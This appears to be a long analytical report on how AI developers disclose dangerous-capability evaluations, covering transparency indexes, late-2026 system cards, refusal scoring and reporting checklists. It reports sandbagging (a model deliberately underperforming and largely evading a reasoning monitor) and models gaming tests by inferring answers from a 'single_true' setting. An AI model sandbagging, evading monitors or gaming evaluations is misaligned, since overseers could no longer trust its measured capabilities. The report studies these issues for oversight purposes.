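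Auditors can also overlook information that a company has published. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found more relevant information than they did on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. They combined both sets of findings before scoring, but audits that rely on a single search may well count some published items as missing.

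The indicators on evaluations had these results:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| List of risks considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
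| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Measured effect of safeguards added in training | 3 |

Companies were much more willing to publish capability results than risk results. Wan and colleagues attribute this to incentives, since good capability scores help sell a model, while evidence of risk could help someone sue the company.

Only four companies got the point for risk results: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google did not, even though Reed and colleagues had found chemical and biological tests to grade in its report. This may be because the index gives the point only for results that a company publishes at release.

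These yes-or-no indicators reveal little about the quality of a disclosure. For example, the imaginary companies Alder and Birch could both earn the index's point for risk results, even if Alder published results from a single virology test and Birch published results from 20 tests with full methods.

The indicators on code and prompts come closest to measuring whether results could be comparable, because an outsider who has both can run the same test on another company's model. Only IBM met this standard for risk tests. The standard is hard to apply to weapons tests, because publishing the prompts could be dangerous. STREAM accepts an attestation for these tests, whereas Wan and colleagues require public code and prompts. A company that reports a secret biology test very well could therefore do well under STREAM but earn no credit for code and prompts under Wan and colleagues' criteria.

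IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the sample (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the indicators and the set of companies changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made some of the others stricter. They also added companies with low scores, such as xAI. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

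A voluntary template can lose respondents even when its fields are precise. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted submitted a report, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business with corporate customers, and a third said its staff were too busy.

Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others. The difference came mostly from subjects such as use policies, not evaluations. The researchers did most of the scoring between July and September 2025, when the code had just been published. The gap therefore probably has more to do with which companies chose to sign than with any effect of the Model Documentation Form.

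### Nine companies in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers newer reports and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected information on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. In risk assessment, which includes dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation and external testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

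These grades are a poor measure of disclosure on its own. The experts judged the quality of the testing as well as the reporting, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. The grading sheets are more useful for this purpose, because the institute's staff sorted every company's evidence under the same headings. They found a risk assessment in each subject from this many companies:

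| Subject | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 5 |
| Hacking | 5 |
| Deception and misalignment | 5 |
| Automated AI research | 4 |
| Manipulation | 3 |

Most of the blanks belong to the four companies that failed. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find weaknesses in real software, but not as part of a risk assessment. OpenAI and Meta have no entry for manipulation, and xAI has none for AI research. A blank may mean that the company ran no test or that it didn't publish the result. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

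Even where all the leading companies have an entry, the contents can be quite different:

| Company and model | Conclusion on biology and chemistry | Main evidence on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Hard to be confident about CB-1; below CB-2 | Trend in capabilities over time; a senior officer's judgment |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | Coding and research tests, most of them internal |
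| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the alert threshold | Five research engineering tasks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Software, machine learning and research tests |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No level given | None |

In biology, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe what the model can do, whereas Meta also describes the risk that remains after safeguards. The "moderate" label for Muse Spark and the "High" label for GPT-5.5 therefore measure different things and do not show that Muse Spark is less capable. On AI research, Anthropic tested specific tasks but did not base its decision on them. Google based its decision on a set of seven tasks and left out two that needed internet access. The reports disclose enough to show these differences, but not enough to determine which model would speed up AI research more.

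Results on the same test can also be hard to compare. Anthropic, Meta and xAI all used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the model must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Anthropic used 35 of the challenges and ran ten trials on each. Meta reported success rates for between one and 30 attempts, and let the model submit up to 100 flags per challenge. The grading sheet for xAI lists the test but not the number of attempts. Meta's single-attempt rate is the natural one to compare with Anthropic's average of 96%, but a reader would first need to check that the challenges, tools and submission limits matched. xAI also used only the text questions from SecureBio's virology test, which includes images, so its score does not cover the full test.

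The sheets contain more about elicitation than the 2025 audit might suggest. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reported extra computing or repeated attempts, and scaffolding with tools. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI reported testing versions with fewer refusals or safeguards. The institute lists the techniques a company mentions, whereas STREAM requires a full description for each test. A company could therefore fill every row in the institute's sheet and still not meet STREAM's elicitation criterion.

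The card for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a longer report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of the evaluations, and the institute used both documents. This is reasonable if the methods didn't change, but readers have to trust that the description of an older model's tests still applies. Google had trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in both 2025 audits. It earned one of the five points for risk disclosures in the transparency index, while Anthropic and OpenAI each earned three. In 2026 it received the same grade as they did for risk assessment, but the institute still placed it slightly behind on the detail in its model cards.

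None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the model the institute assessed. Anthropic had run two such trials with Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had tested novices who used several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those results may still be informative about newer models, but they can't replace a trial on a newer model if its abilities have grown.

The institute showed its experts the list of summaries that California's SB 53 requires, but only as background. The grades therefore don't establish whether companies complied with the law or wrote better reports because of it. (xAI's card for Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025, before SB 53 took effect.)

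The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, which it considers a significant limitation. If Alder reports ten attempts per question, an outside reader usually can't check whether it made ten. The institute points to Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, as one possible way to make companies more accountable.

Public audits may also miss a growing share of what companies disclose. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines how 13 organisations document their models' effects after release, so it doesn't cover capability evaluations. It describes uneven progress and warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The EU's Safety and Security Model Reports, for example, may contain much better evaluation records than the public system cards, but outside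 auditors can't grade them unless companies choose to publish them.

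## How three developers' late-2026 system cards fill the same fields

The audits stop at June 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all released new models since. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Version 5.2 of both Claude models followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards, so the company can offer it to everyone.

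Google DeepMind publishes its full evaluation results in separate safety reports and only summarises them in its model cards. Its *Model cards* page describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" and lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. Someone who checks only a card against a list of fields will probably mark some information as missing that Google DeepMind has reported elsewhere. In the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from 2025, Google DeepMind describes how it built its weapons scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgment. It also warns that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain.

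Cards can also change after publication. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks because it had misconfigured the original runs. OpenAI keeps a change log, so a reader can find the correction, but anyone who copied the scores in the first three weeks has the wrong ones.

### Ten fields in OpenAI's card

The table applies ten fields to the text, but not the charts, in the biology and cyber sections of OpenAI's card. It covers only OpenAI, so it doesn't rank the three companies. Numbers in brackets refer to sections of the card.

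| Field | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Model version tested | Partly: Astra or a "helpful-only" version, but no exact checkpoint (10.1.1) | Partly: Astra, but no exact checkpoint (10.1.2) |
| Safeguards active | Partly: stated for the helpful-only version and for SecureBio's tests (10.1.1.2, 10.1.1.4) | Absent (10.1.2) |
| Number of items | Stated for all four tests at the High level (10.1.1.1) | Stated for five of six benchmarks (10.1.2) |
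| Scoring method | Partly: no marker named for the open answers (10.1.1.1) | Stated (10.1.2) |
| Elicitation | Partly: one general remark, plus the tools for some tests (10.1, 10.1.1.2) | Partly: detailed only for the expert-led tests (10.1.2.5) |
| Runs and uncertainty | Absent (10.1.1) | Partly: attempts for two benchmarks, no margins of error (10.1.2.1, 10.1.2.3) |
| Human baseline | Partly: expert scores without working conditions (10.1.1.1) | Absent (10.1.2) |
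| Sample item | Absent (10.1.1) | Partly: one task, identified by its public vulnerability number (10.1.2.1) |
| Threshold and conclusion | Stated (10.1.1) | Stated in words, without threshold scores (10.1.2) |
| Outside evaluator's result | Stated: SecureBio (10.1.1.4) | Stated: Irregular (10.1.2.6) |

The missing sample items matter most for a protein test that OpenAI is now retiring. OpenAI gives the model five candidate proteins without telling it that exactly one binds to the target. Astra scored 0.0%, although picking one candidate at random would presumably score about 20%. Perhaps Astra usually chose none or several, but OpenAI gives no example answer and doesn't explain the zero. OpenAI did discover from the transcripts, and could not have learned from the scores, that some earlier checkpoints had worked out the number of binders from a software setting whose name included "single_true".

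### The biology conclusions line up

OpenAI and Anthropic have two biology thresholds each, and the definitions are close enough to set side by side:

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High: meaningful help for a novice in creating a known severe threat. Treated as reached | CB-1: meaningful help in making a known weapon, for someone with basic technical training. Reached |
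| Upper threshold | Critical: help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle alone. Not reached | CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Not reached |

Both companies seem to think their models could help a novice with a known threat but fall short of the more dangerous level. The upper thresholds differ slightly. A model that helped an expert design a new pathogen, but couldn't replace one, might meet OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's.

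The evidence behind the two companies' conclusions has much less in common. For the Critical level, OpenAI now uses four tests in which the model predicts laboratory results. Three are new and use unpublished data, so the model can't have read the answers.

| What the model predicts | Best score OpenAI reports for Astra | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package their contents | 0.528 | 0.600 |
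| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through receptors from 35 mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear next in evolving viruses and bacterial DNA | 12.58 | 9.40 (lower is better) |

All four scores are clearly on the safe side of the thresholds, but the thresholds are tentative. OpenAI says that thresholds for the three new tests are difficult to set. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to make changes as it learns more. The tests are also fairly remote from weapons. The last test involves viruses that infect bacteria, and OpenAI acknowledges that predicting their evolution isn't directly relevant to a threat.

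### Only Anthropic reports on people using the new model

Anthropic instead had expert teams work with its model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, had 16 participants each. Graders rated the teams' reports partly on feasibility, and no report so far has scored higher than 3 out of 10 on that measure.

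Anthropic also reports that the model was very useful for reviewing literature and analysing data, but that it cited work that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Some of the teams' problems came from the software around the model, so better software could improve the results even with the same model.

OpenAI's biology section has no equivalent for Astra. It refers to earlier laboratory studies with human participants but gives no results from people who used Astra. This gap matters because a prediction test can't show whether an expert would notice the model's mistakes. OpenAI does give a numerical threshold for every test, though, while it is harder to tell what result in Anthropic's exercise would have meant that the model had reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision not to apply CB-2 but wants Anthropic to clarify this. If the highest feasibility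 score rose to 5 out of 10, for example, a reader of the quoted results wouldn't know whether Anthropic should apply CB-2.

### Human baselines share only a heading

Both companies compare their models with people, so both could complete a field headed "human baseline". OpenAI would enter percentages:

| Test | Experts | Baseline | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 | 31% | 78th percentile, rounded up as an estimate of the 80th |
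| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | 19 | 54% | 80th percentile |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Not stated | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 12 | 36.4% | 80th percentile |

Three of these baselines each represent a single strong expert, while the third row is in effect a group vote. A group usually does better than most of its members, because people who don't know an answer tend to make different mistakes. OpenAI's card for o3 reported the 80th percentile on the tacit-knowledge test as 63%. If OpenAI had used that statistic here, Astra's 63.33% would have about matched the baseline before any adjustment for refusals.

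The ProtocolQA baseline is also puzzling, because the o3 card reported 54% as the experts' consensus score and Astra's card reports the same figure as the 80th percentile. The two statistics could happen to be equal, or one of the labels could be wrong. A template that specified the statistic would at least have required OpenAI to use one label consistently.

Anthropic would enter a length of time for its expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports the teams wrote with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If a working day is eight hours and the teams used all 16 hours, the estimate implies that the model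 made the work about seven times faster.

But that figure depends on the graders' estimate of how long the work would have taken, and the quoted results don't include a control group that did the task without the model. OpenAI's baselines at least come from people who answered the questions.

The two kinds of baseline also measure different things. OpenAI's percentages compare a model with an expert, while Anthropic's days compare an expert who has the model with one who doesn't. A model could beat every expert on a troubleshooting test and still save them little time, for example if most of their work is waiting for cells to grow. OpenAI's 36.4% and Anthropic's 15 days therefore can't be converted to a common scale.

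### Refusals as successes

On the four biology tests at the High level, OpenAI's adjusted scores for Astra count every refusal as a success. The company finds the refusals with automated probes and calls the adjusted scores a conservative upper bound. The same card includes results from SecureBio, which instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation.

Suppose a model answers a share *c* of all the questions correctly and refuses a share *r*. Its score is *c* if refusals count as wrong, *c*/(1 − *r*) if the tester excludes them, and *c* + *r* if they count as successes. OpenAI publishes the first and last of these, so a reader can work out the refusal rate and the middle score, assuming that refusals earned nothing in the raw score:

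| Test | Refused | Refusals wrong | Refusals excluded | Refusals right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 7.3% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 4.0% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 26.7% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 15.0% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The choice affects whether Astra passes in only one of the four tests, the one on tacit knowledge. The percentages for that test are consistent with 38 right answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. The threshold was 48 right answers, so Astra would have passed if it knew at least ten of the 16 answers it withheld. This seems likely, since it was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered. SecureBio's method would lead to the same verdict as OpenAI's.

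The choice of how to count refusals matters more when comparing models. Suppose the models from Alder and Birch, the imaginary companies in earlier examples, would each get half the questions right if they answered them all. Alder's model refuses 5% of the questions at random and Birch's refuses 30%. If both companies count refusals as successes, Alder's model scores 52.5% and Birch's 65%, so the more cautious model looks more capable. If both count refusals as wrong, the scores are 47.5% and 35%, and the order reverses. Excluding refusals gives both models 50%, which is correct here, but only because the refusals are random. Real models are more likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

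The effect also appears when a company compares its own models. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes most of the very large jumps in some reported scores to safety training.

If Alder counts refusals as successes and Birch counts them as wrong, their equally knowledgeable models would score 52.5% and 35%. A reader could correct for this if both companies published their refusal rates, but not from the scores alone.

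The virology test shows this problem. SecureBio ran it on a pre-release checkpoint of Astra and got 57.8%, which is 5.3 points below OpenAI's adjusted 63.1%. OpenAI's result falls to 60.2% when it also excludes refusals, which removes more than half the gap. The remaining 2.4 points could come from the checkpoint, the prompts or variation between runs. According to the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, the test was also part of Anthropic's evidence on CB-1. Anyone who compares the two companies' virology scores needs to know how each treated refusals.

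A more direct solution is to test a helpful-only version of the model, which doesn't refuse. OpenAI did this for the Critical level. On the human protein test, the helpful-only model scored 0.35, slightly lower than the ordinary Astra's 0.40, so removing refusals doesn't always raise a score. OpenAI doesn't explain why it relied on probes instead for the High level. A helpful-only run on the tacit-knowledge test could have replaced a range of 63% to 90% with a single measurement.

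Neither approach would catch a model that deliberately gives wrong answers, because correcting for refusals helps only when the model refuses openly. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge dropped from 84.8% to 68.9% when it was told to do badly. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when told to, but not that it did so on the biology tests.

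### Cyber benchmarks and outside results

In cybersecurity, the two companies share more tests. OpenAI's card and the one for Claude Mythos 5.1 both name ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The two tests are scored very differently. In OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, the model gets five attempts at each of 41 flaws and earns credit for up to 16 intermediate steps. A flaw counts as completely solved if any attempt gains full control over what code the program runs. A model with a 20% chance of doing this on each independent attempt would fully solve about 67% of the flaws and gain partial credit on others. ExploitGym has 869 challenges and gives no credit for partial progress.

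Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, though OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the result. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. It has also slightly changed how it scores ExploitBench since the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous model. On another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, it replaced the public grader because the grader misjudged the causes of some flaws. These changes probably improved the measurements, but they make the new scores harder to compare with older ones.

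The results in the outside evaluator's field partly conflict with OpenAI's own. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts, however, watched Astra break into the official release of a browser and a hardened operating system without human guidance. The difference matters because a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by developing attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems".

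Different test conditions may explain the conflict. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subagents, and the browser attack took 41 hours in total. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, and the card doesn't give their time limit. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI took the more cautious view and classified Astra as Critical. If each result had only a score field, readers would see the disagreement but couldn't interpret it.

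### Stated reasons for withholding details

OpenAI explains its omissions in cybersecurity better than those in biology. It withholds the names of the browser and operating system, their detailed configurations and how the attacks work, because some systems may still lack a fix. For Sandbox Bench, an internal test with 22 challenges, it doesn't name the affected software because all but one of the flaws were previously unknown and it is still reporting them to the maintainers. In both cases, OpenAI could publish more once the fixes are out, although it doesn't promise to.

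In biology, OpenAI emphasises that the questions in the tacit-knowledge test are unpublished, which keeps them out of training data. That is a good reason to keep most of the questions private, but not to leave out every example. OpenAI gives no reason for omitting the number of runs, who marked the open-ended answers, or the conditions the experts worked under.

### Templates and legal frameworks

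OpenAI organises both sections around its own Preparedness Framework. Neither section mentions STREAM, the EU's Code of Practice or California's SB 53. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes closer to an explicit legal link by referring to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote for SB 53 and other regulation. That reference doesn't show which passage meets which legal requirement, as a field-by-field mapping would. Since California accepts ordinary system cards, developers have little legal reason to add such a mapping.

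## Box-ticking: how a complete form can say little, and what limits it

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its elicitation as including "scaffolding and prompting where relevant". That phrase would fill a free-text "Elicitation" field in almost any template. Critics call this box-ticking and worry that a fixed form can make reports worse, because a completed field looks like an answer even if it contains almost no information.

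### How a template can lower the value of a report

Stock phrases are the most familiar problem. Suppose the imaginary company Alder writes under "Elicitation" that it "used a range of state-of-the-art methods appropriate to the risk". It can paste this sentence into the entry for every test and into next year's report. Readers learn nothing about the tools or the number of attempts. Without the heading, they might have noticed that the subject was missing.

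The answer "not applicable" can hide several situations. If Alder enters it under "Human baseline", the task may take months, so that no expert could reasonably attempt it. Alder may also not have wanted to pay for experts, or may have paid for them and disliked the comparison. The checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, is similarly ambiguous. In the instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), "NA" can mean either that a question doesn't apply to the paper or that the information isn't available, though authors must add a short justification. By contrast, the EU's Model Documentation Form gives "N/A" a single meaning in its field for training energy.

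Developers may also treat a form as the most they need to disclose. Suppose Birch, Alder's competitor, used to publish ten sample questions from each biology test. If a new template has room for one, Birch's lawyers may see no reason to release the other nine. The recommended lengths in the EU's form could have the same effect. A provider with 900 useful words to write about its training process may stop at 400 if the form suggests that length.

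Grading can shift effort away from better testing. If Alder has one day left before release, it can gain marks under STREAM by adding details such as the number of questions and the experts' qualifications. It might gain none by spending the day on better elicitation, because STREAM grades only how well Alder describes its testing.

Finally, fields can become outdated as evaluation methods change. "Attempts per question" suits a test in which a model reads a question and writes an answer. OpenAI could truthfully enter "1" for Astra's 41-hour attack on a browser, even though that single attempt may include many separate tries.

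### The case for templates

OpenAI wrote its vague sentence about elicitation without a template. Companies can be uninformative in any format, so the critics need to show that a template makes this worse.

A template should make omissions easier to spot. In a system card of a hundred pages or more, a reader may need hours to establish that the number of runs is missing, but if the template has a field for it, the gap is visible at once. Alder then has to give the number, leave a visible blank, or write something evasive or false, whereas without the field it could just not mention the number. A false answer is legally riskier than an omission, for example under California's SB 53.

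Templates also help honest writers. McCaslin and colleagues note that many in-house teams and outside evaluators run these tests under intense commercial time pressure, so some omissions are probably just mistakes. In spring 2025, Google left out the human score on SecureBio's virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic left out labelled confidence intervals. Safety concerns can hardly explain these gaps, and a shared list would have shown each company what was missing.

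Fixed fields also make grading easier. The two graders of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index agreed on 89% of the answers, and agreement would have been much harder to reach if the 13 companies had written free-form essays.

### Clinical trials and the CONSORT checklist

Medicine has much more experience with reporting checklists than AI does. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) covers randomised clinical trials, in which researchers assign treatments by chance. It dates from 1996 and is now in its fourth version, but the *CONSORT 2025 statement* still describes the reporting of trials as inadequate.

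*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of these differences were statistically significant. Trial reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain properly how researchers had kept upcoming treatment assignments hidden, and about 60% more likely to explain how they had chosen the number of participants.

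This is fairly weak evidence for templates. None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the endorsing journals may have had stricter editors. "Endorsement" could also mean as little as a recommendation in the instructions to authors. Three of the five reviewers were on CONSORT's executive. Turner and colleagues found no evidence that endorsement made reports less complete, which is some evidence against the idea that a form limits what people report. But they measured only the checklist's items, so they couldn't have detected cuts to anything else.

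*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) found that some trial reports changed their outcomes without declaring it, a problem that completeness scores can miss. Outcomes are the measures by which researchers judge a treatment, such as survival after a year. Researchers are supposed to record them before the trial starts, because if they choose them afterwards, they can pick those that make the treatment look good. CONSORT allows changes as long as the published report declares them.

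Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT's website listed all five journals as endorsers. In 58 trials, the published outcomes didn't match the earlier record, and the report didn't properly declare the changes. On average, each trial's report added 5.4 outcomes without saying they were new. Someone who read only a trial's report would have seen a full table of results with no blank fields.

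The journals published 23 of the 58 correction letters that Goldacre and colleagues sent them. *JAMA* rejected all of the letters it received, as did *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT.

The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't rule out that CONSORT helped. It also partly supports templates, because Goldacre and colleagues could detect the switches only by comparing the papers with dated protocols and registry entries. In an AI evaluation, Alder would make a similar switch if it set its threshold at 60% after its model had scored 58%. Its report would contain both numbers, but a grader with only the report couldn't tell which came first.

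### Does anybody check the form?

Some journals require authors to submit a completed checklist with their paper. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) compared such checklists with 12 published trials. Six of the trials needed a specialised version of CONSORT, which none of their authors had used. Of the other six, only one matched its checklist on all six items examined. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a completed form can falsely reassure an editor.

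Three research teams then ran trials that randomised manuscripts to test ways of improving compliance. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) studied compliance with ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reported two trials, one on published results and one on published trial plans. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) tested an intervention that used a specialist.

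| Trial | What the journal did | Manuscripts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Asked authors for a checklist, which nobody compared with the paper | 1,689 randomised | One of 38 items improved |
| Speich and colleagues, results | Emailed peer reviewers a list of ten items to check | 243 analysed | 69.3% of items adequate, against 66.6% without the email |
| Speich and colleagues, plans | The same, with a different list | 178 analysed | 46.1%, against 45.6% |
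| Blanco and colleagues | Had a specialist check eight items and send authors specific requests | 24 randomised | 7.0 of 8 items adequate, against 5.7 |

In the trial by Hair and colleagues, only the description of how the animals were kept improved, rising from 52% to 74%. That may have been one of the easier details to add. The researchers designed the trial to detect rises of about 20 points on a single item, so they could have missed smaller ones. In the two trials of email reminders, the upper end of each margin of error was an improvement of eight points or less, so a large benefit is unlikely.

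Only the specialist made a clear difference. Authors in both groups of that trial had already submitted a CONSORT checklist, so the gain came from the checking and the requests. The specialist spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript. But the trial was small and involved one specialist at one journal. Six of the 24 manuscripts never came back because the journal rejected them, so Blanco and colleagues filled in their scores with a formula.

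*Nature* had more success with its own checklist, introduced in 2013. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* notes that *Nature* sends a paper to reviewers only after receiving the checklist, whereas *Cell* only recommends reporting the key details. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared 223 articles from before the change with 225 from after it, and with articles in other journals. Hair and colleagues describe the early findings on *Nature*'s journals as a significant improvement.

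*The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* reports that *Nature*'s average score on an automated measure rose by nearly two points over a few years. *PNAS* published several reports calling for more rigour, but its score barely moved, from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. *Nature* was pushing its authors on these points generally, so the checklist may explain only part of the rise. Still, the successes and failures fit the idea that a checklist helps when somebody reads it and can delay the paper's publication.

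### Model cards and conference checklists

Model cards are an example of a template that nobody enforces. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, recommends a set of standard sections. *What's documented in AI?* used keywords to identify which of these sections appeared in 32,111 cards from 2022.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
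| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even a completed section could say little. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results, so about 4% of all cards had an evaluation section that did. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as that the model was "not intended for production". Lack of time doesn't fully explain the gaps, since a Hugging Face employee later wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each.

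Stock text can still be useful if software adds a measurement to it. About 85% of the environmental sections matched text from two automated model-building tools word for word, but those tools also track carbon emissions.

Newer cards may be more complete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from the same site and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, but an account of how the model reaches its outputs (interpretability) in only about 20%. The two studies used different methods to select and judge cards, so they don't establish a trend.

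Research conferences went further and made checklists compulsory. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists that authors submitted to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors reported eight of ten items more often than in a sample of 2018 papers, which predated the checklist. This comparison is biased in the checklist's favour, because researchers had read the older papers themselves but relied on authors' answers for the newer ones. After the initial rise, the rates hardly changed from one conference to the next.

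Authors' answers can be unreliable. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide their code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked. If reviewers didn't overlook any code, nearly three in ten of the claims were wrong. In Magnusson and colleagues' data, papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but papers with "yes" to every item were accepted less often than this trend predicts. Some of their authors had probably ticked every item without reading the checklist.

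The forms also fitted some research badly. In 22% of submissions, authors answered "not applicable" to every question about tuning a model's settings. Some commented that they hadn't trained a model, which made that answer correct.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklists to make authors more accountable. The organisers of EMNLP, one of the four conferences, did so in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) then analysed the checklists of 3,214 accepted papers. Of 2,074 "no" answers in the main track that required an explanation, 45% had an explanation of ten words or fewer, or none. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictions. Some authors answered a question about the risks of their work by pointing to a section that discussed only technical limitations.

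Authors apparently knew that these answers would become public, so publication doesn't prevent box-ticking. It may still reduce box-ticking, but Jinnath and Zhao couldn't test this because they had no unpublished checklists for comparison. Their word count is also a crude measure of quality, since an eight-word answer such as "Repeating each run would have cost $2 million" is a good explanation.

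### Unannounced changes in safety frameworks

A required explanation of a change, like a free-text field, can be filled in without giving much information. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that updates its safety framework has to state how and why the framework changed. California requires large developers to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

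In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers learn from such explanations. He collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Developers had published some account of the revision for eight of the pairs. Those eight contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to what the company had committed to do.

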